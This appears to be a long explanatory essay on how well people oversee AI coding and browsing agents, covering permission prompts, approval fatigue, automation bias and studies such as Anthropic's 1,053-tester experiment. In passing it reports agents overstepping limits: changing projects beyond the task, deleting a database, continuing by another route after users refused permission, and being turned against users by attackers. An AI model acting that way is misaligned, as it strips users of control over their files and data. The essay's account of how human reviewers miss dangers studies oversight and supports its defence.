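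What a connection permits can also change after people have become used to it. In July 2026 Anthropic extended its Microsoft 365 connector, which until then could only search and read, to let Claude send email and change files. Administrators had to consent to the new permissions and enable them. An employee who missed the announcement could still think of the connector as a search tool.

Administrators don't necessarily have a full picture either. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84 per cent said they had visibility into how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When respondents were asked for their two main controls on AI, a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least popular answer. These are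 respondents' own estimates, and surveys of this kind often come from firms that sell security products. Still, many respondents who claimed general visibility also admitted that they could not trace every action, and they had little reason to invent that.

### What experienced users understand and refuse

Software developers ought to cope better with permission requests than most people, since they know what a command line is and see such requests every day. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, fourteen of whom used AI assistants daily. They then based a survey on the interviews, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the other 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

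Almost half of the interviewees said they understood what agents do only partly or not at all. Survey respondents were more confident, with 73 per cent claiming full understanding, yet 62.6 per cent doubted that agents were taking the actions they reported. The interviews suggest how people could hold both views. Practitioners mostly understood what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs, but were much less sure how an agent decided when to ask for permission or where their data went. One approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

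Felt and colleagues tested people's comprehension, whereas Salerno and colleagues asked people to rate their own, so the difference between 3 per cent and 73 per cent is not evidence that comprehension has improved. The survey by Salerno and colleagues did not test whether respondents could predict what a given approval would allow.

Their preferences were clearer. The table gives the share of the 107 respondents who chose each answer.

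| Request or condition | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access has clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request does not match the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
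| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator ("root") privileges | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

These are sensible preferences, but a product may give users no way to express them. Whether data is sensitive depends on what is in a file, while permissions usually apply to folders and operations. An agent with read-only access to a project folder can read any passwords or customer list left there. A practitioner who grants read-only access, as nearly all were inclined to do, could therefore expose data they had said they would never share.

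It is even harder to write a rule for "does not match the task." One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's introductory document. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The users had assumed that the task would limit what the agents did, but the permissions did not include that limit.

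Refusals can be equally unclear. A practitioner using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, which is helpful when the new route avoids the danger. Salerno and colleagues therefore want products to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean "not that file" or "nothing that needs my password", but a single "deny" button gives them no way to specify which.

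### Why repeated approval is not a stable preference

One possible remedy is for the system to learn from the user's decisions. If a user has allowed the same kind of request twenty times, the system could infer that the user wants such requests allowed and stop asking. Among the proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, one predicts permissions from a user's past decisions. Two others update their rules each time the user allows or denies something, and the user can't prevent or reverse the update.

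Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval should not, by itself, count as evidence of what a user wants. In their survey, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said the requests all came to look similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests because of a deadline. In such cases, later approvals are weaker evidence of the user's wishes than the first.

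Users' decisions also depend on the circumstances. Among respondents, 30.8 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox. A person may be happy for an agent to delete files in a disposable test environment but horrified if it deletes a client's data. If a system records only "deletion: allowed", the rule it derives leaves out this context. The user never stated that rule and is less likely to notice the mistake once the prompts stop.

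Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour and did not observe anyone answering prompts, so the study can't show what share of repeated approvals are careless. Some clearly reflect a considered judgement. In the study, 57 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they had come to trust, and two interviewees described growing more willing as they gained experience with particular agents. But a record of clicks looks the same whether the user trusted the agent or had stopped reading the prompts. To tell the difference, a system would have to ask the user whether a run of approvals should become a standing rule, and state what the rule would cover.

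## Do people catch dangerous requests when asked to approve them?

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, and that may be right. But a careful reader would also approve nearly all of an agent's requests, because most are harmless.

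### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose that ten out of 10,000 requests are dangerous. Nobody knows the real proportion, which must vary greatly between tasks, but the arithmetic is similar whenever it is small. The table compares five imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Approves, of 10,000 requests | Approval rate | Approves, of the 10 dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the ten dangerous requests and nothing else | 9,990 | 99.9% | 0 |
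| Blocks those ten and 290 harmless requests that look odd | 9,700 | 97% | 0 |
| Blocks 300 requests at random | 9,700 | 97% | 9.7 on average |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous requests and blocks nothing else | 9,998.6 on average | 99.99% | 8.6 on average |
| Approves everything | 10,000 | 100% | 10 |

A perfect reviewer would approve a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. Someone who approves 97 per cent of requests could be stopping every dangerous one or almost none. The 13.6 per cent in the table is the share of dangerous requests that people caught in an Anthropic experiment. A reviewer with that catch rate would let through about 86 per cent of dangerous requests, yet their approval rate would be within a tenth of a percentage point of the perfect reviewer's.

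To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous, and the practical way is to plant some themselves. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports use a similar method with baggage screeners. The screening system projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, and supervisors track how many of these each screener finds.

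Users' settings are clearer evidence of what they think of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule allowing some kind of shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Five per cent allowed any such command. Another 43 per cent let programs such as Python run whatever the agent gave them, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing any command. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

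Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97 per cent therefore covers only the cases where Claude Code still showed a prompt. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

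### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

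The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, for an unsafe approval rate of 86.4 per cent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked.

It follows that people and the automated reviewer both caught 137 of the commands and both missed 110. People stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5 per cent (six of 116) of those it missed. Six cases are very few, but they give little reason to expect that a person checking only what the reviewer lets through would catch many of the commands it missed, unless seeing fewer prompts made that person more careful.

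Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised when that prompt appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who clicked through quickly from the start, fatigue explains less of the drop.

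Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. If they had all stayed as alert as they were then, they would have caught only slightly more overall.

The testers had little reason to care what the command would do, because the code was not theirs, they had no files to lose, and they were being paid to get through a session. Research on browser warnings suggests that such conditions make people look more careless than they are. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often people bypassed security warnings during ordinary browsing. They clicked through a Firefox warning 33 per cent of the time, whereas in earlier laboratory studies between 55 and 80 per cent of participants clicked through slightly older versions of it. In one of those studies, 46 per cent said they did so because they felt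 safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

Developers working on their own projects may therefore catch more than 13.6 per cent. However, two features of the experiment suggest they may catch less. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The vendor also swapped only the text of the prompt, so the command may have been unrelated to what the agent was doing, and most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they were warier of unrelated requests.

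Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making automated review the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer blocked during the study, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. These doubts are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent, but they make the exact figures poor estimates of what happens at work.

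Some evidence comes from real projects. In May and June 2026 Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions are not typical. Even so, the results show that users approving actions manually sometimes fail to prevent serious harm even when they have something to lose.

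This evidence describes how people typically behave. Anthropic acknowledged in the earlier post that letting the automated reviewer approve actions is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A game with many more threats

People playing a browser game caught threats much more often than Anthropic's testers did. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them, compared with about six in seven for Anthropic's testers.

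Players were best at spotting blatantly destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk, and missed only 11.7 per cent of them. They missed 35 per cent of the commands that went beyond the task, for example by opening a file of cloud passwords. Seven per cent of players approved every prompt.

Some of the players' success came from blocking too much. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Among the safe requests, players refused 45 per cent of those to delete the "dist" folder, which holds the output of an earlier build that developers routinely clear before making a new one, and 59 per cent of those to fetch software packages from a company's internal server.

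Wauters warns that the game is unlike daily work, where threats are rare. Players also knew threats were coming and had chosen to play, while Anthropic's testers had no warning. The two studies also used different commands. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from any one difference, but psychologists have studied the effect of rarity for two decades.

### Why rare dangers are easier to miss

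The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The standard experiments use visual search, in which people look at a series of images and report whether each contains a particular object. When Wolfe and colleagues first measured the effect, they reduced the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 per cent, and the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

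Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave specialists in reading mammograms the same cancer cases in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when cancers were common in the set.

Detection keeps falling as targets become nearly as rare as the one in 1,000 that the imaginary reviewers face. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff of a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty kinds each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and players found them in only 27 per cent of the cases where they appeared. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent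 of the time.

People might miss rare targets because they become less able to tell a target from a harmless object (a loss of sensitivity), or because they can still tell the two apart but demand more evidence before they report a target (a change in criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. Rarity made people demand much more evidence, shifting their criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, but did not reliably change their sensitivity.

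A shift in the criterion should reduce false alarms as well as increase misses, and the results of the game are consistent with this. A third of the commands in the game were threats, so it made sense to block anything that looked odd, and players blocked many safe commands. By contrast, a tester who has approved forty harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and will want stronger evidence before stopping work.

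Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people were told after each image whether they had been right. Users of agents get a rough version of this feedback, because almost no approvals lead to harm. Each uneventful approval may strengthen their expectation that dangers are rare.

Rarity is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the game and the experiment. The rise from 7 to 30 per cent in the original study is smaller than the difference between missing a third of threats and missing 86 per cent. People in search experiments also know that they are looking for a target and roughly what it looks like, whereas nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for anything. *Hacking The Human* studied the effect in an email security task, which is closer to approving requests. It treats rarity as something an attacker could exploit, by keeping attacks so infrequent that people stop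 noticing them. The size of the criterion shift is uncertain, because smaller studies reported more extreme results, a common sign of publication bias.

The effect is hard to remove by getting people to slow down or look again. Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image a person had not yet looked at. Adding extra targets worked better. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays.

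But planting targets mainly helped people spot other targets that resembled the planted ones. If the same holds for approval prompts, planting commands to wipe a disk would do little to help a company's staff notice a payroll file attached to an email.

### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is a separate problem, because people respond less to a repeated message even when it is often important. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

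The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of a message when a person first sees it and compares later messages with that model. If they match, the person relies on memory and looks less closely. People don't decide to ignore the message, so telling them to concentrate may not prevent this.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied how people habituate to warnings over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 40 different warnings, each four times a day, and rated how severe each one was. The researchers mixed in ordinary software images, some of them new, to distinguish habituation from general tiredness. Brain responses and eye movements declined within each session and across the week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not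 enough to make up for the decline.

Because participants in the scanner did not have to act on the warnings, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones for three weeks. The researchers secretly ran the app store. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested, and about a third of the lists included an alarming one, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had been told to refuse these apps and had passed a quiz on which permissions to look for.

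Students refused 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning refused 55 per cent, while those who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing refused 76 per cent. Boredom with the task can't explain this difference, since both groups did the same task for the same time. Seeing the same style of warning each time caused part of the first group's decline.

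Risky requests were about as common here as threats were in the browser game, so the decline did not depend on dangers being rare. The decline also occurred with few messages. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, while Anthropic says its users may face dozens or hundreds of decisions. Anthropic's testers faced both conditions, with a single danger in a long run of similar prompts.

After three weeks, the students whose warnings never changed still caught four times as large a share of risky requests as the testers did. The students knew exactly what they were looking for and could read it in plain words in the warning.

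### Warnings that most people heeded

In the early 2010s, many security researchers thought users ignored warnings whatever designers did. Akhawe and Felt tested this on 25.4 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. The browsers counted how often people clicked through, meaning they dismissed the warning and went on to the site. The data came from people who shared usage statistics with the browsers' makers.

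| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's identity warning, which people clicked through more than twice as often as its Firefox equivalent. Firefox's version showed a picture of a policeman and had "untrusted" in the title. It also remembered a user's decision about a site by default, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, which would have given its users more practice at dismissing it.

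The wording and layout of the page do not explain the whole difference. Chrome refused to open certain important sites, such as PayPal, when it could not verify them, so its count left out some of the warnings people were most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The Firefox figure also comes from users of a test version. Extra clicks seem to have mattered little. Firefox required three clicks to get past its identity warning and Chrome one, but Chrome's users also clicked through malware warnings more often, even though Chrome required two clicks for those and Firefox one.

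The pattern across the rows may matter more for agents. Almost every warning about malicious software or phishing was correct, but identity warnings often result from a harmless mistake in a site's set-up, and people had learned to expect this. In Chrome, they clicked through the most common identity error 82 per cent of the time and did so fastest, with about half of those clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, which were less common, 57 per cent of the time, with half of those clicks coming within 2.7 seconds.

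An approval prompt is a weaker signal of danger than any of these warnings. A browser shows a warning because it has found a sign of danger, while a coding agent set to ask before every command shows a prompt whether or not the command looks dangerous. The user therefore learns almost nothing about risk from the fact that a prompt appeared, and has to find any danger by reading the text.

### Commands without their effects

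Approval prompts often don't show what makes a request dangerous. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. They judged that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both.

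One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". This is a routine way to install software, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt did not show the file's contents. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example with "cargo build", which turns source code into a working program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the same command can copy the user's login key and change their command-line settings. Even someone who read either prompt carefully could find no reason to reject it.

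Long commands can be hard to check. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user approved it and chose not to see further prompts for "sed -i", a command that edits files directly, which allowed Codex to make other edits of this kind without asking.

Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent described the permanent loss of some or all of the data, or a leak that nobody could reverse. Like other collections of public reports, this one does not show how often prompts fail. It also can't establish why users turned the prompts off, though Zhong and colleagues attribute it to the hundreds of prompts that a single session can produce. Seventy per cent of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and an AI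 agent did much of the sorting under the researchers' supervision.

Wauters's game partly tests whether showing a command's effect would help. Players most often missed the threat in "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored elsewhere in the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server, but 65 per cent of players approved the command. Players missed three threats of this kind 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code.

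People seem to respond more to details in the main text of a browser warning than to details they have to click to see. Chrome described the specific error in the main text, and its users responded quite differently to different errors, even though they clicked the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6 per cent of identity warnings. Firefox described the error in a second window, which people reached only after they had started to bypass the warning, and the type of error made little difference to what they did there.

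## Why do people accept wrong AI outputs?

The bookkeeper made her other mistake when she scheduled £1,840 for payment because the agent's table listed it as a debt. A clearer prompt would not have prevented this, because she already had a finished result and had to decide whether to believe it.

### Overtrust, automation bias, anchoring and complacency

Researchers have several terms for believing a machine too readily. They are easy to confuse because a single incident can involve all of them.

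Overtrust means relying too much on a system in general. Lemkin, for example, kept believing Replit's agent after it had deleted his database.

Automation bias appears in a single decision when a person follows a recommendation against the evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and could revise their estimate after seeing an AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold switched to the wrong side to agree with the AI. The chance of following a wrong recommendation was higher than 7 per cent, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. In another 29 assessments, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake.

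People can also make errors of omission, where they fail to act because a system has raised no alarm and they assume all is well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and put automation bias at no more than 9 per cent in either group. It measured only how often participants switched to wrong advice, so the figure excludes errors of omission.

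Anchoring occurs when people see a figure or answer before forming their own, and it pulls their judgement towards it. An expert who would have estimated 20 per cent on her own might see the AI's 40 per cent and settle on 30. She has not accepted the AI's recommendation and may feel that she made up her own mind, but its figure has moved her estimate to the wrong side of the decision threshold.

Complacency means that people monitor a system less when it usually works. It resembles habituation, except that people get used to the system's success rather than to the look of a message. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI, one of whom described complacency this way: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

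### Rejecting correct advice

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two mistakes people make with machines. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to adopt its errors. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms.

A person can reduce one of these errors by making more of the other. The bookkeeper would have avoided the £1,840 mistake if she had ignored the agent's table and reconciled all twenty-seven suppliers herself, but she would have had no use for the agent. For the same reason, an experiment that gives people only wrong advice cannot distinguish participants who judge the advice well from those who reject all of it.

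*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) found signs of disuse among 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants examined four real security flaws in software and chose between two possible fixes for each. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, and let them choose again. AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the labels, but some switched to the fix labelled as human-written, and some admitted that the label was their reason. Both fixes passed the relevant tests, so switching did not necessarily leave anyone with worse code, but those who switched because of the label had trusted it over their own reading of the code.

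### Analysts and the wrongly cleared email

Security analysts at large companies spend much of their time on emails that staff have reported as suspicious, most of which are harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether a Microsoft agent helped 167 professional analysts sort such emails. Each analyst judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious, and earned four points for each malicious email they correctly identified and one for each harmless one.

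One group of analysts worked without AI, while another saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added two errors to each queue by reversing the verdicts on one harmless email and one malicious email and attaching a plausible justification to each. The table shows how often the analysts were right.

| Email and agent's verdict | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
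|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 83% | 54% |

The differences are statistically significant only for emails that the agent had cleared. The agent made analysts much better at recognising harmless emails and much worse at catching an attack that it had missed. Given the mix of emails in the queue, these rates work out at about 21 correct judgements out of 25 with the agent and 17 without it. The improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Both groups would have caught about four of the five malicious emails, because the attack that the agent missed cancelled out any help it gave with the ones it recognised.

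Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and the table supports this, but they came closer to doing so with its "non-malicious" verdicts. Analysts working alone caught 83 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly labelled "non-malicious", so there was evidence against those verdicts.

The analysts had reason to rely on the agent, however, because Bono had told them, accurately, that about 95 per cent of its "non-malicious" verdicts were correct. Someone with twenty such emails to review has good reason to spend less time on each, and will then sometimes miss a malicious one. The order of the queue may also have led analysts to miss some. Those with the agent first saw the emails it had flagged, then a long run of almost entirely harmless ones, and people tend to miss rare targets in such runs. The group without AI saw the emails in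 random order, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order.

When the agent in Microsoft's product judges an email harmless, the product closes it without showing it to an analyst. Bono, who works for Microsoft, argues that the trial supports this practice because analysts mostly agree with the agent about such emails. The practice does save analysts a great deal of time. But analysts in the trial caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent had cleared, and Microsoft's product would have closed those emails without anyone looking at them.

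### Programmers and code that passes its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake the checks did not detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions and might miss errors.

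Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 79 per cent of the cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the study required, but much of it could not have revealed the problem. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

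In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

The experiment also gives limited evidence of complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Nobody wrote the same code without AI, so the study cannot show whether participants would have made fewer mistakes alone.

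One proposed shortcut is for programmers to review a brief statement of what the code should do instead of the code itself. Such a statement can be written as an assertion, a line that checks a program's result and raises an error if the result breaks some condition. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions correctly described short functions. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, which means they accepted about half of the wrong assertions. Their confidence was roughly four out of five whether the assertion was correct or not.

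The gap was widest for a function that listed the items two lists had in common. Ninety-two per cent of participants recognised the correct assertion, but 10 per cent spotted the error in the incorrect one, which failed if an item appeared twice in the first list. As with the refund error, participants had to think of a suitable example to notice this. Participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123.

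### Insecure code since 2022

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that participants who had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

Other studies have not consistently replicated the first finding. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10 per cent. In a study of 25 participants, Asare and colleagues found that GitHub's Copilot improved security only on the more complex problem.

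Mousavi and colleagues' own experiment involved 44 professional developers, who each completed one task with Copilot and another without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let an application read a Gmail account with its owner's consent. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program working, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security, and every solution had security flaws, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Only eight developers acknowledged that their unaided code was insecure, and only three said so of the code they had written with Copilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

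Copilot was running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so these flaws are a poor guide to what current models produce. The developers' habits may have changed less. Only two deliberately raised security with Copilot. When the researchers later reopened the saved chats and asked it to improve the code's security, it corrected 13 of 14 insecure or missing protocol settings but left several flaws in the Gmail program. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) also found that developers rarely raised security, and it suggests that general distrust does not make people check. Most of its 14 participants said they did not fully trust AI with security, yet none mentioned security in their first prompts and only two caught unstated security problems without a hint.

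### Noticing a compromised agent

In all these experiments, the agent or assistant made ordinary mistakes, or the researchers simulated such mistakes. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker has turned an agent against its user. They recruited 303 people, most of them frequent AI users, for realistic tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking travel. Afterwards, they asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

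Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something. This count is generous because it includes anyone who answered "unsure". The rate was 20 per cent with a reminder beside every response and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work. Before the tasks began, about three-quarters of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI.

One participant explained, "I was more focused on solving problems." Whitten and Tygar had already argued that security is usually a secondary goal. An agent gives people even less reason to think about security, because someone who has asked for help mainly wants to know whether the job is done, while someone who gets an unexpected email from a stranger may wonder whether it is safe.

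### How much expertise helps

In Li and colleagues' study, 6.8 per cent of people with advanced technical expertise noticed a problem, compared with 9.6 per cent of other users. Li and colleagues think the experts judged the quality of the agent's output and took the process behind it for granted. That explanation may be right, but a gap of under three percentage points is weak evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing problems.

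Other studies found mixed results on whether experience helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference in that study. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, knowledge of Python or use of AI predicted accuracy. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught a larger share of malicious emails than senior analysts did, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported emails.

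If that is right, recent practice at the particular task may matter more than seniority. This would also fit Mitchell and colleagues' example of experts relying on AI too much, in which an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Expertise can also lead people to rely on AI too little. *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which experts were especially reluctant to take algorithmic advice.

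### Why explanations can fail

Even skilled people miss errors, and showing them how the AI reached its answer may not help. Kaufman and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding a plain-English comment to some of the assertions. They expected the comments to help, but even accurate ones made no significant improvement over no comment. People were less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with accurate comments. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment, rating their confidence at 4.25 out of five on average, compared with 3.99.

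An agent that works through dozens of web pages has much more to explain. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of the participants affected noticed. The agent's record included the estimate, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

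The second study tested three shorter summaries. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Many participants said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mainly shows the agent's plan, and an agent can make a careless error while carrying out a sensible plan.

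For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Participants judged answers, half of which were wrong, with this display and with the ordinary one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
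| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster. Accuracy rose slightly, but with only twelve participants, that could easily be chance. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, and people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it again.

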